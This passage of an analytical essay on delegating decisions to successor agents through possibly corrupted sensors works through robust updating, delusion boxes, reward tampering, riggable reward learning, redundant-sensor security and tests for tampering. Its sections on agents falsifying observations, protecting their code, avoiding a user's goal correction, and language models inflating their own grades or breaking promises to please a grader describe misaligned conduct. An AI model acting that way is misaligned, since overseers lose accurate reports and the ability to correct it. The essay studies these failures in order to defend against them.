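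The value of caution depends on how wrong the prior is. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a contest between a defender and an adversary, and finds that robust planning guarantees better results only when the defender's prior misjudges the adversary's intentions. A parent can use this finding only if it can tell when its own prior is misleading.

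Worst-case reasoning is sometimes less pessimistic than it sounds. In *Robust Probability Updating*, van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015) treat the choice of message as a game against an opponent who wants to make the truth as hard to predict as possible. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and must truthfully announce either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". After hearing "1 to 4", an agent that ignores how the announcer chose the statement gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. If the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true number, the cautious answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. These are also the correct probabilities if the announcer tosses a coin whenever both statements are true. In the Monty Hall problem, the cautious answer is the familiar 1/3 for the contestant's door and 2/3 for the other closed door. Van Ommen and colleagues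 concede that real senders rarely want to be as uninformative as possible, but the worst-case guarantee also holds when nobody knows how the sender chooses.

The parent also has to decide when to apply the worst-case rule. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that applying it before an observation can give a different answer from applying it after. Suppose that 80% of machines are sound and the parent knows nothing about the channel. Running every machine without looking is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 whatever the channel does, so a parent that plans for the worst case in advance decides to run them all.

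Suppose a successor applies the same rule after it sees green or red. Either way, every machine that shows that color might be faulty, so the successor stops the machine. The parent ends up with 0 instead of 40. The successor has guarded against two worst cases that can't both be true, because 80% of the machines are sound.

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the conflict to two different games. If the adversary must commit to its policy before the reading appears, the parent's plan is right and the successor should follow it. If the adversary can act after the reading, for instance by sabotaging the machine once the light comes on, the successor's caution is justified. The two approaches agree if the set of possibilities is "rectangular", meaning that any allowed probabilities for the readings can be combined with any allowed credence after green and any allowed credence after red. The machine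 example is not rectangular because the 80% links what is possible after green to what is possible after red.

*Learning Against Nature* (2026) also favours choosing the rule in advance. It judges rules by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than it could have done had it known how the signals arose. Rules that look for the worst case after each signal often put all the probability on a single state. The rule chosen in advance to minimise the largest possible regret avoids such extremes. Even unlimited data does not reduce that regret to zero, because the agent still doesn't know what process produced the data.

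A parent can also combine the two approaches, using a prior for the world and the worst case for the channel. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, do this for a sender that chooses both the receiver's options and its information. In one application, the sender is a person's present self and the receiver is the same person later. A voter wants to choose a candidate on competence, but fears that closer to the election they will seek out gossip and be swayed by it. In slightly simplified notation, the present self values a menu of options A and a planned source of information σ at

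$$V(A,\sigma) = \inf_{\pi \in L(\sigma)} \sum_{s,\omega} \nu(\omega)\,\pi(s \mid \omega)\,v\big(c_s(A),\omega\big).$$

Here ν is the prior over states ω, v is the present self's utility, and c_s(A) is what the future self will choose after signal s. L(σ) is the set of sources that might replace the planned one, and the present self expects to get the worst one.

Kitano and Yanagita allow only replacements that are at least as informative as the original, because they study leaked information, not false information. By Good's theorem, extra information can do harm in their model only if the two selves want different things or start from different probabilities. A parent worried about corruption can keep the formula but fill the set with corrupted channels instead. If the parent is sure that tampering happens at most 10% of the time, and equally often with sound and faulty machines, the worst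 channel in the set inverts the observation 10% of the time. Delegating to the naive successor is then worth at least 46 − 12.6 = 33.4, whatever the adversary's aim.

### When delegation attracts the attack

That guarantee requires the 10% limit to hold after the parent delegates. While the parent stops every machine without looking at the sensor, nobody gains by altering the readings. Once a successor acts on the readings, an adversary that gains whatever the parent loses has a reason to alter them. If delegation raises the rate of complete inversion from 0.1 to 0.5, the value of delegating falls from 33.4 to −17 per machine, and the adversary gains the difference of 50.4.

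The decision to delegate changes the probability of tampering, so Good's theorem doesn't protect the parent here. The parent should therefore use the tampering rate it expects if it delegates. If it thinks the adversary will respond with probability r, delegation is worth 33.4 − 50.4r, which is positive only if r is below 66%. A successor that knew the new rate would stop the machine on either colour, and the parent would lose only the 33.4 it had hoped to gain.

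How strongly an adversary responds depends partly on what it can find out. In the simulations in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, a defender with a misleading prior and no allowance for the worst case lost about 0.01 in efficiency for every 0.25 increase in the probability that the adversary observed its choice. The robust plan's results hardly changed. Those losses are small, but an adversary that knows the successor's decision rule can do much more damage in the machine example, because it knows which colour will make the successor run a faulty machine. It can also leave the sensor alone during a trial, so that the parent measures a low tampering rate, then invert the readings once the successor is in charge.

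## When the successor can alter its own observations

A successor may already control part of its evidence channel, which an outside adversary would have to break into. The successor may run on the same computer as the sensor's software, decide where the camera points, or write the log that it later reads. Whether it has a reason to misuse that control depends on how its designers defined success.

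### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this kind of control as a delusion box that sits between the world and the agent. If the world produces the observation o′ and the agent has loaded the program d into the box, the agent receives

$$o = d(o').$$

At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The initial program passes every observation through unchanged. In the machine example, one available program returns green whatever the sensor shows.

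Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn about their environment and maximise expected utility, but have different utilities. The reinforcement learner's utility is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. Let p be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box brings a reward of 1 if the box exists, so it is worth at least p. Leaving it alone brings r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once

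$$p > pr + 1 - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. A successor that gets 1 for each green light and 0 for each red one has an r of 0.58 and a threshold of 0.70. The threshold rises as the successor's prospects without altering its observations improve, but it stays below 1 as long as r does. An agent that explores enough to become nearly sure of the box will therefore use it.

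The agent may start trying to use the box much earlier, because the derivation assumes that honest work earns the maximum reward when there is no box. If honest work earned r in that case too, and a failed attempt to use the box earned nothing, the threshold would be r, or 0.5 instead of 0.67.

The goal seeker's utility is 1 when its observations first show that it has reached its goal, and halves with each step of delay. If the box can produce those observations in three steps and the real work takes eight, the agent will use the box once the probability that it has one exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. The prediction seeker earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation. Once it believes that it has a box, it programs the box to output something predictable.

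The knowledge seeker prefers observations that its prior made improbable, because those rule out the most hypotheses about its environment. Real observations can help it distinguish between the environments that contain a box, but the output of a program it wrote itself can't, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers an idealised version that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

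This conclusion also depends on the box having no source of randomness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the knowledge seeker may prefer real observations if the box can't generate random ones and the agent can't already predict the world. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the problem in a simulated grid with a noise source next to the agent's starting position. Two agents that seek improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise indefinitely. A third agent, which values observations for how much they change its beliefs, explored normally. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) had shown that an agent of this type doesn't count noise as information.

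Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But it is a poor choice of successor for a parent with a machine to look after. It would not tamper with the sensor, but it might run a machine that may be faulty just to find out whether it breaks.

### When the agent's code can change too

So far, an agent loses nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so something could stop the agent from collecting its rewards. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code.

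In the simplest case, the reinforcement learner either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and receives a reward of 0. While its code is intact, it can set its reward to 1 at every step, so it receives the maximum reward exactly when it survives. Its best policy is therefore the same as the survival agent's. It can also protect itself, because it can falsify the reward while leaving the rest of the observation unchanged.

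The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a harder choice, because they have to replace the observations that would warn them of danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, but it doesn't become a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't by itself bring new knowledge.

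A successor's tampering can make it harder for the parent to correct it later. A successor that depends on false green lights would lose them if the parent repaired the sensor or replaced the program, so it has a reason to prevent both.

### Three ways to score a successor

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner judges its success by what it observes. A designer could instead judge success by the successor's later estimate, or by its present expectation of what will really happen. To compare these in the machine example, suppose the successor has a switch that fixes the light on green. Its planning software correctly predicts what the switch does, but the software that interprets the light always treats green as coming from a working sensor. The successor will therefore run the machine whenever it sees green.

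| What the score measures | Sensor left alone | Light fixed on green | Successor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations: 1 for each green light | 0.58 | 1 | Fix the light |
| The successor's own later estimate | 46 | 79.3 | Fix the light |
| Its present estimate of the real outcome | 46 | −20 | Leave the sensor alone |

With the light fixed, the successor reports 79.3 every time, although always running the machine is worth −20. Only a successor that maximises its present estimate of the real outcome refuses to use the switch. A trial where the successor can't reach the switch won't distinguish this design from one that maximises later estimates, because both give 46 and make the same choices.

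Maximising the real outcome sometimes means tampering with the sensor, and the tampering then serves the parent. Suppose an unrelated fault already sticks the light on green 80% of the time. Letting the naive software act on the light is then worth −6.8. A planner that knows about the fault would do better to lock the light on red, which stops every machine and is worth 0.

Scoring a system by its own assessment is also dangerous with trained language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

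The difference was largest when the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. The grade exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed much of the inflation but left considerable overconfidence. When the models classified film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. The models could write down a high number without believing it, whereas a successor that deceives itself has to change what it believes.

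### Why a successor that remembers cannot fool itself

Self-deception fails if the successor conditionalizes, remembers what it did to the sensor and knows what that does to the readings. Let m be the act of tampering, a any later action, and e the readings that might follow. The law of total expectation gives

$$\sum_e P(e \mid m)\,E[U_a \mid m,e] = E[U_a \mid m].$$

The left side is the average of the estimates the successor will hold after tampering. The right side is what it now expects from the action, supposing it tampers. If tampering affects only the sensor, the right side equals the successor's estimate without tampering. For example, with the light fixed on green, the successor still values running the machine at −20.

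The successor can raise its estimate by improving the machine, which changes the right side of the equation, but the higher estimate is then correct. Fixing the light gives up the 46 that the uncorrupted sensor is worth, so a successor that will remember fixing it would refuse to do so, even if it were scored on its own later estimate.

This protection applies to the average estimate, so a badly chosen score can still reward the successor for altering its observations. Suppose a parent rewards the successor for each machine that it is at least two-thirds confident is sound. With the honest sensor, this happens after every green light, or 58% of the time. If the successor installs a filter that randomly changes 69% of red readings to green, it will see green 87% of the time. Even after allowing for the filter, its confidence after green is just above two thirds. The successor has updated correctly,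 and its average confidence is still 60%, but it earns the reward 50% more often even though its evidence is less useful.

The successor can raise its average estimate without improving anything only if it has a gap in its memory or a mistaken model of the channel. The naive software in the previous example has a mistaken model, even if a log records the use of the switch.

Forgetting alone may not be enough for the successor to deceive itself. Suppose it fixes the light at green and erases every trace of having done so. If it later assigns a probability of 20% to having done this, it values running the machine at 49.4 after seeing green, so the deception works. If it assigns 70% or more, it stops the machine. If it knows that its design would always lead it to fix the light, it should assume that it has done so, and it learns nothing from green. The travellers to Shangri-La were in the same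 position, since they knew that their memories would be the same whichever route they took.

Salow's result adds another exception, for a successor that can't tell which evidence it has received. A clear record of each reading removes this exception only if the successor can't alter the record.

### Utility that refers to the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way to make an agent care about the real outcome even though it has to learn about the world through observations it can falsify. The agent first learns a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the states of the world that the model infers:

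$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent can't observe directly. In the machine example, utility would depend on the machine's inferred condition and on whether the successor ran it, and the colour of the light would matter only as evidence.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be certain of three predictions in four and has to guess the other, so it scores 0.875 on average. If it overwrote its observations, it would lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it leaves them alone. In a second example, the agent's utility depends on a variable that it never observes and has to infer from two others. It expects to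 do worse if it overwrites its observations of those two, so it again leaves them alone.

Hibbard also proves that such an agent wouldn't change its own utility function to gain utility from false observations, because it would judge the change by its present utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, so it doesn't cover Ring and Orseau's agents with modifiable code.

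Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about agents in general. His approach also requires describing what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description must then match something in that model. If the description is "the machine is sound" but the learned model has only a variable for the colour of the light, carelessly matching the two would bring back the original problem. Finally, the agent protects its observations only while it needs them. In a completely predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model loses nothing by blinding itself, but a parent that uses the same sensor for other purposes could still lose something.

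### Causal diagrams and the reasons to tamper

Work on corrupt-reward decision processes deals with how an agent can learn when some of its observed rewards are wrong. In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study when an agent would want to corrupt its observed rewards. They derive two rules from causal diagrams that have separate nodes for the agent's decisions and the rewards it maximises. The agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative.

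When a successor can act on its own sensor, its graph has an arrow from an earlier action to the reading. If the score counts green lights, another arrow runs directly from the reading to the reward, so falsifying the reading may increase the reward. If the score is the real outcome, the reading can affect it only through the successor's decision to run or stop the machine. The successor then has a reason to clean the sensor but no reason to lock it on green. This assumes that the later decision will make good use of the reading. The planner that locked a faulty light on red had another reason to interfere, because it knew that the naive software would misread the light.

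A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't show that one exists, because an arrow indicates only that an influence is possible.

Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to assess remedies. If the reward function itself could be tampered with, for example by changing the loss from a ruined machine from 200 to 10, the remedy is to have the agent evaluate all future outcomes by its current reward function. Running the machine after a red light is then still worth −157.1, even if the successor is later made to value something else.

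This remedy leaves open how the agent should treat legitimate changes. Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which a user wants diamonds, but the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user. The agent can also change the reward function itself. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. Two other agents judge plans by their current reward function. The one that anticipates how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. The one that plans as if its reward function will stay the same doesn't avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. An agent that plans for future changes therefore protects its goal from the parent's corrections as well as from accidental changes.

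In another version of the grid, the agent can instead tamper with the reward function's input by covering parts of its view with fake diamonds, like taping pictures to a camera lens. Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal by calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers adding the fake diamonds can still believe that the goal area is empty.

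An agent rewarded for its beliefs might change the model that produces them, which brings back the danger of scoring a successor by its later estimate. Everitt and colleagues therefore have the agent evaluate future beliefs with its current predictive model. If the successor's current model includes the switch, the successor predicts that green will leave the probability of soundness at 0.6, and it gains nothing by installing software that would report 0.931.

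The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. The analysis also assumes that the reward function and the predictive model affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect them, the agent might have a reason to change them, for example to convince someone that it will cooperate. Even when these conditions hold, the remedy removes only the incentive to tamper. A successor can still break its sensor by accident, or faithfully pursue a reward function that was wrong from the start.

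### Learning that the successor cannot steer

A successor may also have to learn what the parent wants, and it could try to influence the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it, and defines two conditions that such a learning process should meet.

A process is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects to learn, on average. Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probability that the process gives each of them after the complete history h. At every stage, given what has happened so far, the sum

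$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

must then be the same for every policy π. This is the counterpart of the earlier result about self-deception, with reward functions in place of estimates.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the agent learns about its reward function only by learning facts about its environment μ:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

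Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a child who asks either its mother or its father which career to pursue, and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if that is the right career, while becoming a doctor brings only 1. If the mother and father are sure to agree, asking either reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If an independent coin toss decides each parent's answer, the child can't make "banker" more likely but can still decide whose answer counts, so the process is unriggable but influenceable.

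Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. The child asks the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 whichever career is right, because it ends with 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both reward functions. Riggable learning can also discourage an agent from learning. In a simulated grid where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either and went for the banker's money. It valued this at 4.9 because it still counted both careers as equally likely to be right. By the doctor's reward function, which it knew it would have learned by asking, the result was −0.1.

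An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, with the goal of winning as whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the goals for the two colours. The probability that its goal is a white win stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but after the swap its goal is for its opponent to win, which is much easier to achieve because it can lose on purpose.

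The same thing can happen with a sensor. Suppose half of all machines are sound and the successor can swap the sensor's two colours, but its naive software will interpret them as before. With or without the swap, its average credence in soundness is 0.5 and its average later estimate is 35. But the swap lowers the true value of its policy from 35 to −85, because the successor now runs the machines it should stop. A parent that checks only whether the averages match will not detect this loss.

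Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent that must follow whatever instructions an envelope will contain in an hour can write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead follow the instructions the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. Similarly, the successor could be required to act on what the sensor would have shown if the successor had left it alone. The successor would then have to work out that reading, which may be impossible after it has destroyed the evidence.

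Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A parent that wants to be able to correct its successor may therefore have to give up protection against rigging, or settle all the important definitions in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a genuine correction if nobody would have made it in the imagined situation. Even an agent that can't influence which answer it learns may use undesirable means to learn it sooner, such as interrogating the user.

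### What trained agents have done

All these remedies specify what the successor should maximise, but training may produce something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how strongly language models act on their beliefs about what is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores them. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and trained copies of them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For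 an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, even against its developers' wishes. The researchers didn't test whether the models would falsify their own observations, so the results don't show that such a model would tamper with a sensor.

Agents in a simpler experiment did manipulate their own signal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used a common reinforcement learning algorithm to train agents that were rewarded for relieving a simulated need. The agents could also reset the need directly. The experimenters capped the total reward from doing this, and completing the task was the best policy in every setting they checked. The agents still learned to relieve the need and leave the task undone, and did worse than agents without the signal. Analyzing the best policy would not have revealed this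 behavior, because training didn't find that policy.

A modest penalty for each reset restored the task. In the machine example, a successor that maximises its own later estimate gains 79.3 − 46 = 33.3 by fixing the light, so the parent would have to penalise each use of the switch by more than that. The parent would also need to detect that use without relying on the successor's report.

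## Independent channels and tests for tampering

A parent needs another source of information to detect tampering without relying on the successor's report. Several channels can provide it even if the parent can't vouch for any one of them. The parent then assumes that at most q of the channels are corrupt, instead of assuming that the sensor is uncorrupted. This is weaker than assuming that every channel is uncorrupted, because up to q of them may deliver anything.

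### Learning from rewards that may be false

Everitt and colleagues, in their 2017 work on corrupted rewards, examine how much an agent can learn under such a premise. Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward in each state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a true reward function $\dot R$ and a corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes the reward

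$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

although its designers care about $\dot R(s)$. For the house robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower, C turns every reward into 1 in the shower and changes nothing elsewhere.

If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can guarantee good results. Everitt and colleagues measure results by regret, the true reward an agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. They prove that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function hides the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it acts the same way. If it averages a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it averages 0.1 in the other. A robot that distrusts the reward it observes in the shower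 and bakes cakes instead is no safer, because the cake reward might be the false one.

Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the corruption by assuming that the rewards in certain "safe" states are always true and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They don't assume that observed rewards are always close to the true ones, because the shower example violates that assumption.

The limit doesn't help much if the agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. Even an agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence about true rewards can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that aren't safe. With a hundred such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent settles on the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts the false reward.

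An agent does better if it can learn about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent observes from both states that state 1 has a reward of 0 and state 2 has a reward of 1. If either reward were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, which contradicts the assumption, so the agent can be certain of both rewards.

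An ordinary learner would see the 0 only in state 1 and the 1 only in state 2. It would be left with three possibilities, because it could rule out only the case where both rewards are the reverse of what it saw, which would require two corrupt states.

Two observations were enough here because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent couldn't have known which to believe. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can always learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of states that give false observations. Fewer than half of the observations from more than 2q states can be false, so a majority vote gives the right answer. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state and that all true observations of a reward agree.

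### Why control engineers also count to 2q

Engineers who protect physical systems from attack arrived at the same number. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a system, such as a power grid, with p sensors:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A\,x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C\,x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}.$$

Here x is the system's state and y is the list of readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes, and C (unrelated to the corruption function) describes what the sensors measure. The attacker adds e to the readings. It controls a fixed set of at most q sensors, but it can add numbers of any size in any pattern, so the defender doesn't need a probability for each attack.

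Fawzi and colleagues prove that readings from T moments always reveal the initial state if and only if, for every possible difference z between two states,

$$\big|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz)\cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,\big| > 2q.$$

The left side counts the sensors whose readings would differ at some point. Any two states must therefore produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

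If up to q sensors may be corrupt, q + 1 sensors aren't enough. Suppose the machine has two sensors that make no errors unless corrupted, and at most one is corrupt. If one shows green and the other red, either the machine is sound and an attacker falsified the red reading, or it is faulty and an attacker falsified the green one. Each explanation involves one corrupt sensor, so no calculation can determine which is true. A third sensor would rule one out, because that explanation would then require two corrupt sensors. The same argument works for any q. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker can falsify q of those readings, and the result will be the same as if the other state were true and the attacker had falsified the other q.

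The two results differ in what the channels have to measure. In Everitt and colleagues' result, the channels all observe the same reward directly. In Fawzi and colleagues' model, the sensors can measure different things, and a sequence of readings can provide information that a single reading can't, such as speed from successive positions. In both cases, fewer than half of the channels can be corrupt. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems in their model can tolerate any number below half, although calculating the limit for a particular system is hard in general.

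A system with too few sensors may still be able to act safely. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) have the controller choose an action that is safe in every state that could explain the readings. The set of such states is finite if the state could be determined from the sensors left after removing any q of them. In the machine example, with two error-free sensors, the controller stops the machine whenever the sensors disagree.

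*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows a drawback of this caution. The paper concerns mobile networks in which a monitor can switch control from an untrusted learned program to a simple, verified fallback. A monitor that considers every state consistent with the readings keeps the network safe if there is no measurement noise. But an adversary that can push the system close enough to unsafe states can force the fallback whenever it likes.

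Channels that the adversary can't reach help more than additional channels that might be corrupt. In Al-Eryani's example network of six cells, adding a third protected counter inside the base stations raised the number of corrupt channels the network could tolerate from two to all six that depended on customers' handsets. With only two counters, the network could tolerate two corrupt channels if the counters were adjacent, but only one if they were as far apart as possible.

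### Three sensors on one machine

The machine's sensors make ordinary errors even when they are honest, so a majority of honest sensors can still be wrong. Suppose there are three, each 90% accurate and with errors independent of the others. The successor runs the machine if at least two show green. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972,$$

and delegation is worth 0.6 × 0.972 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.028 × 200 = 56.1, compared with 46 for one sensor.

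Suppose an adversary knows the machine's condition and makes one sensor always show the wrong colour. The majority is then right only if the other two sensors are both right, which has a probability of 0.81. Delegation is still worth 48.6 − 15.2 = 33.4, whereas with only one sensor, the same tampering would reduce its value to −80. If the adversary controls two of the three sensors, the majority is always wrong, and delegation is also worth −80.

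The successor could instead require all three sensors to show green.

| Sensors the adversary controls | Value if two greens are enough | Value if all three must be green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.1 | 43.7 |
| 1 | 33.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | −80 | −8 |
| 3 | −80 | −80 |

Requiring all three sensors to show green greatly reduces the loss when the adversary controls two of them, but it also lets anyone who controls one sensor keep every machine in good condition idle. If the adversary controls either two sensors or none, this stricter rule is better when the probability that it controls two is above about 15%.

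If the parent knew that one particular sensor was honest, it could ignore the other two and be sure of 46, even if both were corrupt. This is more than the 33.4 it can count on when it knows only that at most one of the three is corrupt.

The parent may be able to identify the corrupt sensor from the record, because two honest sensors agree 82% of the time, while an honest one and an inverted one agree only 10% of the time. After removing the inverted sensor, the successor can run the machine when the other two both show green, which is worth 47.8. But if the adversary controls two sensors, those two always agree, so the honest one appears corrupt, and removing it would leave only corrupt sensors. Like the vote, this comparison therefore depends on at most one sensor being corrupt.

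A shared cause of failure can make that premise false. Suppose an adversary has a 1% chance of breaking into each of three sensors. If the break-ins are independent, the probability that it controls at least two is about 0.03%. If all three use the same password, that probability is 1%, and adding sensors with that password doesn't reduce it. *Distort to Detect, not Affect* (2022) explains that, in industrial control systems, methods that compare redundant sensors fail when an attacker has compromised all the sensors that measure the same thing. When choosing q, the parent should therefore count as a single channel everything that one password, supplier, power line or software update could corrupt.

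### Looking for tampering in the record

A parent with only one sensor can still check whether its readings look normal. A working sensor shows green 58% of the time, and one that is stuck on green 20% of the time shows green 66.4% of the time. The parent needs about 200 rounds to detect this difference with an 80% chance of catching the faulty sensor and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a working one. The number of rounds grows roughly with the inverse square of the fault rate, so a sensor that is stuck 2% of the time would take about 21,000 rounds to detect.

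A tamperer that shows green 58% of the time at random, regardless of the machine's condition, will keep passing this test. Its readings have the same frequencies and the same lack of pattern as untampered ones, so a more sophisticated test of the colours wouldn't detect it either. The successor still reports 79.3 after each green, but running the machine is worth −20, and delegation is worth 0.58 × (−20) = −11.6.

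An adversary that can see the machine can do more damage without changing how often green appears. If it shows green for every faulty machine and for 30% of sound ones, green still appears 58% of the time, but delegation is worth 0.18 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −62.

Replaying old readings, as the Stuxnet worm did, has much the same effect as choosing colours at random. According to *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020), an attacker can replay readings without detailed knowledge of the system. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows that a standard statistical detector is useless against replay when the control system meets a certain stability condition.

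The usual remedy is to disturb the system and see whether the readings respond. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) describes physical watermarking, in which the controller adds random noise to its commands and checks that the readings change as the model of the system predicts. This can expose replayed readings, because an old recording doesn't reflect the new noise. The noise also disturbs the process, which makes control somewhat worse.

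The parent can adapt this idea by secretly including some machines that it knows are faulty. An honest sensor shows red for 90% of them, but the random tamperer shows red for only 42%. Seven such machines are enough for a useful test. If the parent raises the alarm when four or fewer show red, it gets a false alarm from an honest sensor 2.6% of the time and catches the tamperer 88% of the time. Each test also loses 20 on average, because an honest sensor occasionally shows green for a faulty machine and the successor then ruins it. The method fails if the tamperer can recognise the test machines and leave their readings alone.

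### Checking how the successor changes its mind

The parent may see only the successor's credences, without knowing what evidence produced them. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, provide a test for this situation. If $\pi_k$ is the successor's credence in a claim at step k, its total movement over n steps is

$$m = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (\pi_{k+1}-\pi_k)^2.$$

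They measure uncertainty by π(1 − π), which is highest at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. The reduction in uncertainty is

$$r = \pi_0(1-\pi_0)-\pi_n(1-\pi_n).$$

If an agent updates correctly, m and r are equal on average, whatever the source of its evidence. Over a single step, m − r simplifies to $(2\pi_k-1)(\pi_k-\pi_{k+1})$, which averages to zero because a correct agent's next credence must average to its present one. An agent therefore fails the test if it keeps changing its mind without becoming more certain, or if it becomes certain with too little movement.

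Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. A single record can fail the test if its movement is extreme enough. For example, if an agent updates correctly, starts at 0.5 and ends up certain, the probability that its total movement exceeds 2.69 is below 5%.

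In the machine example, movement and the reduction in uncertainty both average 0.151 with an uncorrupted sensor. If the sensor is stuck on green 20% of the time and the successor is naive, movement averages 0.143 and the reduction in uncertainty averages 0.156. With only one step and two possible readings, the test amounts to counting greens, so it still needs about 200 rounds. It would detect nothing if half of all machines were sound, because the factor $2\pi_0-1$ would be zero.

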